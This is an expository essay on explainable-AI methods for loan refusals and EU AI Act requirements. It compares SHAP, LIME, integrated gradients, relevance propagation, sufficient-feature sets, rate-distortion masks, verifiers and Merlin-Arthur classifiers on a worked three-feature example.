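Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to calculate which methods best fit the law. They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

- Faithfulness: including only features that influenced the output, leaving out none that did, and covering the model's full rationale.
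- Robustness: giving similar explanations for similar inputs, and resisting manipulation.
- Complexity: using few features, and giving enough detail.

The legal expert among them then assessed which properties each article requires. For Article 86, they treated the first two faithfulness properties, stability and brevity as mandatory, and resistance to manipulation as partly required. A method's score for each group is

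w = Σ λs rs / Σ λs,

where rs is its rating on property s, divided by 5, and λs is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The final score is the average of w over the three groups. It is zero if the method does not suit the article, for example because it cannot explain individual decisions.

SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, ranked first for Article 86 with an average of 0.80 (1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity). Anchors, which searches for a short if-then rule, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to select rules, scored 0.67. CEM and DiCE, which search for small changes to the input, also scored 0.67 in the published ratings, but the paper lists only the top three.

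The ranking depends on the ratings, which are expert opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after consulting the literature. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings. If CEM's rating for including every relevant feature were one point higher, its score would rise to 0.70, putting it in second place. SHAP has a larger lead, but its 5s for faithfulness assume exact Shapley values, which are hard to compute for a large network. If an approximation earned 3s instead, SHAP's score would fall to 0.67, behind Anchors.

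The ranking also compares methods that answer different questions. SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to a decision, Anchors finds conditions sufficient for it, and DiCE finds changes that would reverse it. A high score means that experts think a method answers its own question well, but it does not show whether Article 86 requires an answer to that question. The list of properties is still a useful checklist for a bank and its lawyers, though Sovrano and colleagues warn that a score does not prove compliance.

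### Transparency as computability

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) start from the demand that people be able to see the factors behind an algorithm's decision. They treat this as a precondition for any right to an explanation. They call an implementation transparent if its result depends on the input itself and not on which approximation of it the computer received, since digital computers can only approximate numbers such as π.

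They prove that a problem has a transparent digital solution exactly when it is computable. A problem is computable if one program can approximate the correct answer for every valid input, to any requested accuracy and with a guaranteed limit on the error. Some problems are not computable. For example, a medical scanner may have to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than the image has unknown values. No program on a digital computer, including a neural network, can solve every case of two standard versions of this task. An idealised analogue machine that handled real numbers exactly could solve some versions, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one.

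A bank may still be able to explain its network despite this negative result, which concerns finding a solver that is correct for a whole class of problems. Boche and colleagues also show that a trained network with ordinary activation functions is itself computable, so the bank can always recalculate a score.

A difficulty does arise when the bank turns a score into a decision. If scores could take any real value, a computer might approximate one ever more closely without determining whether it was just above the threshold or exactly on it. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that no program can classify every continuous input correctly when two classes come arbitrarily close together. This problem disappears if the inputs are rounded and bounded, because a finite table could then list every answer. The researchers caution that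 a computer cannot always check whether rounding has preserved the original problem. That limit matters for physical measurements, but much less for a bank that already records income in whole euros and employment in months.

Ordinary classifiers can therefore meet the computability requirement easily. A network with a billion weights can meet it, even though no applicant could learn anything from those weights.

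### Does the law need a justification instead?

Górski, who wants applicants to receive a justification, thinks this approach answers the wrong question. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. An expert's opinion does not bind a Polish court, and even a judge who agrees with it must give reasons beyond the expert having said so.

He is right that explaining a model does not by itself justify its decisions. Nothing in the loan network shows that the bank may lawfully consider how long an applicant has been in their job. Under European data protection guidelines, which Górski cites, an organisation should likewise explain why the data it used are relevant.

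But the comparison with a judge leaves out the fact that an appeal court can overturn a ruling if the stated reasons are wrong. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that her income is too low and cites its duty to check that she can repay. The letter contains facts, a legal provision and an argument, as Górski recommends. She then proves that her income is high, and the bank runs the network again. The network still refuses her, because income was never the reason. If the letter had cited the missed payment and she had shown that it belonged to someone else, the network would have approved her.

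A bank can test any justification it plans to send by asking whether the decision could change if the applicant disproved the stated reason. The bank cannot answer this question without knowing how the model behaves. European and US law both support this test, since both require the bank to describe what it really used to make the decision.

Górski's own proposal also relies on a technical explanation. He suggests that a language model could write the justification from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, supported by a set of logical rules because language models can make false statements. If the explanation methods gave wrong output, the justification could be wrong too.

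## Finding a small set of features that settles the output

The refused applicant's missed payment and newer job are sufficient for her refusal, whatever she earns. Wäldchen and colleagues extended this idea to sets of facts that settle an output with high probability, and studied how hard it is for a computer to find the smallest such set.

### Relevant sets

Let Φ be the decision function, x the applicant's input and S a set of features. Hold the features in S at her values, draw all the others at random, and call the result y. The set S is δ-relevant if

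P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

In words, the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when only the features in S are known. The set of all features meets this condition at δ = 1, and every set meets it at δ = 0, so the goal is to find the smallest set that meets it at a high δ.

The table gives this probability for some sets in the loan example. In the second column, all inputs are equally likely. The other two columns change only the share of people who have spent over two years in their job.

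| Held at her values | 50% have over two years in the job | 90% do | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Income, missed payment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Time in job, missed payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network approves people with a missed payment on record only if they have both a high income and over two years in the job. If half of people have a high income, half have over two years in the job, and a quarter have both, the missed payment alone preserves the refusal with probability 0.75. If instead 90% have over two years in the job and 45% have both, the probability drops to 0.55.

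The explanation therefore depends on the background distribution, from which the random values come. A bank that requires δ = 0.9 and assumes that half of people have long service must name both the missed payment and the newer job. If it assumes that 10% do, the missed payment is enough, and its letter would leave out the only fact the applicant can change. Wäldchen and colleagues draw every value independently with equal probability, which suits a mathematical analysis, but a bank could equally use last year's applicants, its current borrowers or the whole adult population.

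Fixing another feature can also lower the probability. If her income is held fixed as well as the missed payment, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because her high income counts in her favour.

Both complications disappear at δ = 1, because a set must then preserve the decision for every possible combination of the other features' values. The probabilities of those combinations don't matter as long as none is zero, and a set that passes still passes when a feature is added. If dropping any feature would make the set fail, it is a minimal sufficient set, which many papers call an abductive explanation or prime implicant. The refused applicant has only one such set, made up of her time in the job and her missed payment.

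### How hard the search is

The loan network has eight possible sets of features, few enough to check by hand. A network with thirty yes-or-no features has over a billion, and a computer might have to try 268 million ways of filling in the other 28 features to check one set that fixes two.

Complexity theorists group problems into classes by how much computation they need. NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether some choice of inputs makes a logical formula true. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a vast number of cases meet a condition. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem that requires searching for a candidate and solving a PP problem to check each one. They exclude δ = 1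 because checking a set then means ruling out any counterexample, which is a somewhat different problem.

Wäldchen and colleagues start their proof from a problem that other researchers had already shown to be this hard. The problem is to decide whether the first k inputs of a formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining inputs make it true. They give each of the k inputs a twin, and explain a case in which every original is 0 and every twin is 1. Fixing an original then corresponds to choosing 0 for that input, and fixing its twin corresponds to choosing 1. A fast method for finding relevant sets would therefore also solve the older problem.

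Part of the difficulty comes from sets whose probability lies almost exactly at δ. There is no strong reason to require 0.9 rather than 0.89, so Wäldchen and colleagues introduce a probability gap γ. The computer must answer "yes" if a δ-relevant set of size k exists and "no" if no set of that size is even (δ − γ)-relevant. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

Sampling can now replace exact counting. The computer fills in the free features at random n = 2 ln 3 / γ² times, rounded up, and accepts the set if the decision stays the same in at least a share δ − γ/2 of the trials. For γ = 0.1 it needs 220 trials, however many features the network has. The test errs at most one time in three, and repeating it and taking the majority answer can make errors as rare as needed. The gap lowers the problem to the class NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that random sampling can solve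 quickly with a small chance of error. The computer must still search through all the candidate sets.

Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. An algorithm that always returns all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. The theorem concerns growth as d increases and doesn't rule out a good method for any particular size, but it leaves little hope of a fast method that works well for every network.

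These, too, are worst-case results. The proofs build a logical puzzle into a function that a ReLU network of moderate size can represent. A network trained to predict repayment may contain no such puzzle. Wäldchen and colleagues note that people routinely solve practical cases of problems that are NP-hard in general, but conclude that getting more than a heuristic requires restricting the problem. A bank could do this by using a simple scorecard, or by asking for a minimal sufficient set, which takes only one check per feature, instead of the smallest one.

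### Rate-distortion explanation

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a heuristic for large networks, based on the theory of lossy compression. In that theory, a sender transmits as little as possible (the rate) while limiting the error in what the receiver reconstructs (the distortion). *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who share an image classifier. Alice has a picture that it classifies as a monkey, and can send Bob only a few pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the classifier. Alice should send the pixels that make Bob's picture most likely to also be classified as a monkey.

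The distortion of a set S is the average squared change in the network's output,

D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²].

For a yes-or-no decision, every change in the decision counts as ½, so a set is δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. If all loan inputs are equally likely, the missed payment alone has a distortion of 0.125, and adding time in the job reduces it to zero.

To avoid searching through sets, the method gives each feature a score s_i between 0 and 1, and these scores form a mask. A feature with a score of 1 keeps its actual value, one with a score of 0 takes a random value n_i, and one in between takes a mixture, y_i = s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) n_i. The computer then looks for the mask that minimises

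D(s) + λ(s1 + … + sd).

The second term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with every feature kept. A larger λ gives a shorter explanation but allows more distortion. Because the scores vary smoothly, the computer can improve them by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks. Gradient descent may stop at a mask that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

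The loan network is small enough to solve exactly. With all inputs equally likely and λ = 0.07, the best mask gives income a score of 0, time in the job 0.76 and the missed payment 0.92. Rounding these scores to 0 or 1 recovers the minimal sufficient set.

Each adjustment requires the average distortion over all random fills, which can take many samples. Macdonald and colleagues avoid sampling by splitting the distortion into two parts, ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½Var[Φ(y)]. They then need only the mean and variance of the output, which they estimate by passing means and variances through the network one layer at a time. They treat the values entering each layer as normally distributed. A weighted sum of such values is still normal, but a ReLU turns all negative values into zero and so distorts the bell curve. They replace the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.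 For a neuron whose total z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

E[max(0, z)] = σf(μ/σ) + μF(μ/σ),

where f is the standard normal density and F the probability of falling below a given value. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives about 0.4, whereas applying the ReLU to the mean would give 0. The approximation also has to deal with correlations between neurons. One version ignores them, and another keeps a compressed record of the strongest ones.

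They tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST, with a 99% accurate network, and on colour photographs from STL-10, with a larger network that was 93.5% accurate. For a handwritten six, the mask highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. For 50 images from each collection, they then started from random images and restored the original pixels in order of their scores. On the digits, the distortion fell faster with their method than with any of seven established ones. On the photographs it fell fastest at first, but other methods did better once many pixels had been restored. The method is designed to minimise almost exactly what this test measures, which makes its lead on the digits less impressive.

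### Choosing the number of features in advance

Because λ controls the size of an explanation only indirectly, someone who wants 100 pixels has to find a suitable value by trial and error. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta instead limit the sum of the scores to a chosen k and minimise the distortion within that limit. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats two steps:

1. Find the features, at most k of them, for which a higher score would reduce the distortion fastest, and form a mask v that gives them 1 and the rest 0.
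2. Move the current mask part of the way towards v, by setting s to s + η(v − s), where the step size η shrinks over time.

A mixture of two masks within the limit is also within it, so the algorithm never has to correct an overshoot.

On the digits, Macdonald and colleagues tried limits such as 50, 100, 150 and 200 of the 784 pixels. Larger limits mostly added pixels to those already chosen. They allowed up to 2,000 rounds, but the masks hardly changed after the first 50, which took seconds. The photographs have 150,528 features, counting each colour separately, and the limits ranged from 2,000 to 50,000. With small limits, the masks kept parts of a monkey's face and body, and larger limits added more of its body and its tail.

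A mask that is best for 100 pixels may be poor for 200. On the photographs, averaging the masks for many pixel limits gave lower distortion than the original method at every size. For the digits, a direct search for the best ordering of all the pixels was also feasible, and it gave the best results overall. The same search on the photographs would need a table with nearly 23 billion entries.

### What to put in place of the missing features

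An image with most of its pixels replaced by random noise is unlike anything the network was trained on. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) warns that the explanation may then depend on how the network behaves on inputs its training did not cover. Replacing the pixels with a constant colour or blurring them causes the same problem. The paper suggests using a second network to fill in realistic content.

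But realistic replacements can hide which features the network uses. Suppose everyone with a missed payment has been in their job for two years or less. If the bank holds the missed payment fixed and fills in the other features realistically, it will never draw anyone who has been in their job longer. The missed payment alone will then preserve the refusal with probability 1, even though the network would approve this applicant if she had been in her job for more than two years. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta used random noise partly because fitting the replacements closely to the data can obscure the classifier's reasoning.

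I doubt one distribution will suit every purpose. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats real applicants needs realistic combinations of features. An applicant who wants to know which facts about her the network used is better served by drawing each feature independently, because this removes correlations that would otherwise make it hard to tell which fact affected the output.

Kolek and colleagues also change what counts as a feature. A single pixel means nothing to a viewer, so they apply masks to other descriptions of the input, such as wavelets, which combine to form an image's smooth regions and edges. For a network that recognises musical instruments, a mask over sound frequencies can show whether the network relies more on their loudness or their timing. The mathematics stays the same, and the result may be easier to understand.

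### Deleting features one at a time

A bank that wants certainty can use a verifier. This is a program that receives a network and a permitted range for each input, and either proves that the decision never changes within those ranges or finds an input that changes it. Ignatiev and co-authors applied this approach to neural networks in 2019 by translating the network into logical constraints. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) both describe their procedure, which starts with all the features and tries to delete each in turn. For the refused applicant, it goes as follows:

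1. Let income vary. The network refuses both (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), so delete income.
2. Let time in the job vary too. The network approves (1, 1, 1), so keep time in the job.
3. Hold time in the job fixed again and let the missed payment vary. The network approves (1, 0, 0), so keep the missed payment.

Three checks yield the minimal sufficient set. One pass is enough because a feature that the program can't delete at one step can't be deleted later, when fewer features remain. This holds only at δ = 1. At δ = 0.7, a program that tests time in the job before income would keep time in the job, because income and the missed payment together reach only 0.5. It would finish with time in the job and the missed payment, although the missed payment alone reaches 0.75.

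The order in which a program tests features can decide which explanation a person receives. For the second applicant, with the input (0, 0, 1), a program that tests income first gives her newer job and missed payment as the explanation, while one that tests time in the job first gives her low income and missed payment. Both explanations are true, but they suggest different things for her to work on. A bank should therefore fix the order in advance, or list all the minimal sufficient sets when there are only a few.

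### What the guarantee covers

Most verifier-based work on images, including VeriX (2023) and its successor VeriX+, lets each free pixel change only slightly. The limits in later tests range from 0.001 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A proof that certain pixels settle the answer therefore covers only cases where no other pixel changes by more than the limit.

Such a limit would make the loan explanation worthless. If each of the applicant's three features could move by at most 0.01, the network's score would stay below 0.03, far under the threshold of 0.5. The verifier would prove that no features need to be fixed to guarantee the refusal, so the minimal sufficient set would be empty. For credit decisions, free features need to range over all the values applicants can have, which usually makes verification harder.

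### Shrinking the network to speed up the proof

Deleting features from a large input takes hundreds of checks, and each one can be slow. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the work by first merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score in the chosen class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, the features that remain fixed are sufficient for the original network too.

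If the ranges overlap, the result is unclear. The program takes an input on which the smaller network seems to change its answer and runs it through the original. If the original's answer changes too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the merging caused a false alarm, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The program starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at a time, up to the full network. Given enough time, it ends with the same set as ordinary deletion.

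Bassan and colleagues tested this on digits, on small photographs of objects from CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs from GTSRB. They measured set sizes at a time limit of 100 seconds for the digits, 1,000 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 seconds for GTSRB. The parameter counts in the table follow from the layer sizes they list.

| | Digits | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | about 0.4 million | about 4.2 million | about 0.6 million |
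| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest change to a free pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average time with ordinary deletion | 3.5 minutes | 31 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| Average time with merged neurons | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, ordinary deletion | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, merged neurons | 204 | 308 | 231 |

They also checked the output of Anchors, which finds sets by sampling in about a second or less. Its sets were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the objects and 17% of the traffic signs. A second sampling method, SIS, did worse on all three. These results are poor for anyone who needs a guarantee, but Anchors is designed only to find sets that are sufficient with high probability, and a single rare combination of pixel values can make a set fail this test.

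### The limits reached by 2026

Testing features in groups would save time, but two features that are each safe to free may not be safe to free together. For the second applicant, the bank can let either income or time in the job vary without changing the refusal, but if both vary, it might approve her. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating the most that each feature could move the result towards each rival class. If the amounts for a group add up to no more than the chosen class's lead over every rival, the program can free the whole group at once. It then recalculates the amounts and looks for more features to free.

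Experiments compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, two of which had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Running FAME first and finishing with VeriX+ cut the average set for a convolutional digit network from 160 to 114 features and the time from 57 to 34 seconds. For one traffic-sign network, the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds, but the average set grew from 313 to 333 features. The sets are minimal in both cases, meaning that no single feature can be removed, so one minimal set can be noticeably larger than another for the same image.

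The largest test used a compact network with five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. VeriX+ repeatedly ran out of time or memory on it. FAME always finished, and its main stage took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report that this stage freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, but that the complete procedure freed an average of 241. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the final stage can only free more pixels. By either figure, more than half of the image stayed in the explanation. FAME relies on cautious estimates, so some of those pixels may not have affected the answer.

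### Training a classifier to show its evidence

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) build the explanation into the model. One program, Merlin, receives the whole input and selects a few features. Another, Arthur, receives only those features and predicts the class.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the selected features are informative. Suppose that pictures of boats and of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, though neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. To prevent this, a third program called Morgana tries to select features that lead Arthur to the wrong answer, for example by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's input doesn't show which program chose the features, and Arthur can answer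 "Don't know!". During training, Arthur stops relying on sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something more informative, such as part of the boat.

Two test results, completeness and soundness, show how well this worked. Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's features, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to trick Arthur into naming a wrong one. If both are high, then under certain conditions Merlin's features must carry information about the true class. Specifically, if Arthur can limit failures of either kind to a share ε of cases against the best possible Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class within some group containing at least 1 − ε of all cases.

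This can't always be extended to the full data set, as one of their examples shows. One class has six pictures of a single fruit each and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures of a single fish each and one of all six fruits. Merlin sends a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, or one case in seven. But every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so an observer who sees one can't tell which class it came from. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation, and it is difficult to measure in complex data.

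The approach could still be useful to regulators. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) suggests that the law could require commercial classifiers to work this way, with an auditor playing Morgana and trying to fool Arthur. The auditor would need test cases with known classes, but not a model of how features are distributed. However, a bad classifier would look sound if the auditor's attack were weak.

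For a lender, the guarantee would be about whether the selected facts indicate default among real applicants, which is closer to a justification than anything a verifier can prove about the network. But the bank lacks the true classes for the people who receive refusal letters, because it doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

There are also too many individual pixels for Merlin to select from easily, and they are too hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) first converts an image into recognisable concepts, and Merlin and Morgana choose among those. The researchers report better results than with pixels on complex images. They acknowledge that two quantities in the theoretical guarantee, the feature correlation and Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, generally can't be estimated from data, so they treat the theory as motivation. The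 guarantee also doesn't cover the conversion, so if the program that extracts concepts mislabels something, Arthur can reason soundly from a false premise.

### Guarantee, size and readability

A certified set of 300 pixels can be useful when shown as a picture, but a letter listing 300 facts wouldn't help a loan applicant. US rules discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons. If the smallest set that guarantees a refusal has twelve features, the bank can lower δ until four are enough and disclose this.

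Because its proofs are cautious, FAME may return a sufficient set that includes features the network ignores. Listing those features as reasons would conflict with the US requirement that reasons describe the factors actually considered. Rate-distortion explanation tends to have the opposite fault, since a short mask may leave out a fact that matters in some cases.

A lender can use a fast heuristic to choose a few features, then use sampling to estimate how often fixing those features preserves the refusal. If the network is small enough, the lender can also try to prove with a verifier that fixing them always does. A proof may be feasible for the basic *PDx* lending network, which has fewer parameters than any of the three networks that Bassan and colleagues explained. The image experiments allowed only tiny changes to the inputs, so they don't show whether it is.

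If the bank can only use sampling, its letter might read: "We refused your application because of a missed payment and the time you have spent in your job. When we combined these two facts with other details from last year's applications, our system refused at least 95% of the time." An auditor with access to the network and last year's files could check the 95% figure in an afternoon.

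## Scoring how much each feature contributed

A letter that names the missed payment and the newer job does not show which counted for more. US lenders have to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so they need a way to rank features. Attribution methods do this by giving each feature a number for its contribution to one output.

The main methods give different numbers for the refused applicant. To compare them, let F be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval:

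F(x) = max(0, x3 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)).

A positive score then counts towards refusal. Her input is (1, 0, 1), meaning a high income, a newer job and a missed payment.

### Gradient maps

The simplest score is the slope ∂F/∂xi, which measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The slopes for all the features form the gradient. For a photograph, showing the size of each slope as brightness produces a map of the pixels that affect the output most. Computing the gradient takes little more computation than running the network, because one backward pass through the layers gives every slope.

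For the refused applicant, the slope for the missed payment is 1. The inner neuron's total is x1 + x2 − 1 = 0, the point where a ReLU changes from flat to rising and has no single slope. Software usually sets the slope there to 0, which makes the gradient (0, 0, 1). Time in the job therefore gets a slope of 0, even though more than two years in the job would have got her the loan.

This result depends on how the network is written. Replacing the inner neuron with x1 + x2 − 1 + max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) leaves every output unchanged, but the same convention now gives (−1, −1, 1). Few inputs to a real network fall exactly on a kink, but flat regions are a more common problem. For the second applicant, (0, 0, 1), the inner neuron's total is −1, so small changes in income or time in the job don't change the output. Both slopes are therefore 0 under any convention, even though changing both facts would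 get her the loan.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and shares it out among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the features. If neuron j has relevance Rj, the basic rule gives neuron i in the layer below

Ri = Σj (ai wij / Σk ak wkj) Rj,

where ai is the output of neuron i and wij is the weight on its connection to j. Each neuron therefore receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the next neuron's total. Practical versions adjust the rule to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, so it is about as cheap as a gradient.

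In the loan network, the outer neuron starts with a relevance of 1. The missed payment added 1 to its total and the inner neuron added 0, so the missed payment receives all the relevance and the scores are again (0, 0, 1). Her newer job mattered because it kept the inner neuron at 0, but it scores 0 because this rule passes no relevance to a neuron whose output is 0.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

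Integrated gradients compares the applicant with a baseline, a single reference input x′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to her input, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IGi = (xi − x′i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at usually a few dozen to a few hundred points, so the method takes that many times as much computation as a plain gradient.

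Sundararajan and co-authors designed integrated gradients to satisfy two axioms, which *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarises. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. It also requires a zero score for any feature that the function does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for two networks that give the same output for every input. The plain gradient fails both for the refused applicant.

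Her scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0, 0), an approved applicant with a low income, a newer job and no missed payment, the inner neuron stays at 0 along the whole path to her input and F rises at the same rate as x3, so the scores are (0, 0, 1). If the baseline is (1, 1, 0), an approved applicant with a high income, over two years in the job and no missed payment, F equals max(0, 2t − 1) at a fraction t of the way along the path. F stays at 0 for the first half, then the shorter job and the missed payment raise it equally, so the scores are (0, 1/2, 1/2).

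Each result correctly accounts for the difference between the applicant and someone the bank approved. Comparing her with more similar applicants also gives conflicting scores. Time in the job gets the whole score if the baseline is applicant (1, 1, 1), who differs from her only in having been longer in the job, while the missed payment gets the whole score if it is applicant (1, 0, 0), who differs only in having no missed payment. A bank that chose the baseline after seeing the results could report almost any split between the two features.

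Images have the same problem. A black image is a common baseline, but the formula then gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognised a magpie partly by its black feathers.

### LIME's local linear fit

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model g that matches the outputs as closely as possible near the original. It minimises

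Σz π(z)(F(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original and Ω(g) penalises models that use many features. The coefficients of g are the scores.

The loan network has eight possible inputs, so LIME can use them all. Each feature in g is 1 if a copy keeps the applicant's value and 0 if the copy changes it. We leave out the penalty. If all eight inputs count equally, the scores are −1/4 for income, 1/4 for time in the job and 3/4 for the missed payment. If each changed feature divides a copy's weight by three, the scores become −3/16, 9/16 and 13/16. As the weighting concentrates on the applicant's closest neighbours, the scores approach 0, 1 and 1.

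The last set of scores matches what happens when one fact changes at a time, while the first describes the network more broadly. A user who keeps the software's default width chooses between them without noticing. The line g may also fit badly. With equal weights, it gives the applicant 0.75, although F is 1.

For a larger network, LIME typically runs the network on thousands of randomly altered copies of the input, so its scores can change from one run to the next. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME the lowest rating, 1 out of 5, for stability.

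### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For an attribution, the players are the features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The score for feature i is

φi = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where N is the set of all d features. The formula averages the change over every order in which the facts could emerge. With three facts there are six orders. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the probability of refusal starts at 3/8 and ends at 1.

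| Order in which facts become known | Income | Time in job | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, job, payment | −1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Income, payment, job | −1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Job, income, payment | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Job, payment, income | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Payment, income, job | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Payment, job, income | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| **Average** | **−2/24** | **7/24** | **10/24** |

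The averages add up to 5/8, the gap between her result and the starting probability.

Much of the method's appeal comes from a theorem that, once v is fixed, only the Shapley value satisfies a short list of axioms. For example, features that contribute equally must get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v must get zero. But the axioms do not determine v, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether the resulting scores measure importance.

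Defining v involves choosing a background distribution, which also affects relevant sets. Marginal Shapley values draw the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while conditional values draw them from people who share the known facts. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between being true to the model and being true to the data. With conditional values, a feature the network never uses can get a nonzero score because it is correlated with one the network does use.

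### How SHAP approximates them

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets. Computing Shapley values is in general #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. The widely used program SHAP therefore offers several shortcuts, including KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP, which *ShapG* (2024) describes as ways to reduce the number of calculations.

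SamplingSHAP averages over randomly chosen orders instead of all of them. KernelSHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, but gives a set of k known features the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. It also requires the fit to be exact when no features are known and when all are. With these weights and every set included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets. For models built from decision trees, a specialised algorithm can calculate exact values quickly, as a hospital team did in *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*.

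The approximations can get the ranking wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs to small models with six to ten yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked all the features correctly for only 113 inputs. For about 70% of the inputs, it reversed up to eight pairs of features, out of 45 pairs in a ten-feature model. Some of those mistakes may involve features with nearly equal scores, which would matter less.

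### The same refusal under each method

| Method | Income | Time in job | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, slope 0 at the kink | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, all inputs weighted equally | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| LIME, nearest inputs only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
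| Shapley values, all inputs equally likely | −2/24 | 7/24 | 10/24 |

Every row follows correctly from its method's definition. But a bank using any of the first three would tell the applicant only about the missed payment, not about the one fact she can change.

### A score for a fact that made no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva reject Shapley values for explanation because of cases like income's score of −2/24. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Income is irrelevant here because the refused applicant's only minimal sufficient set leaves it out, but its Shapley value is not zero.

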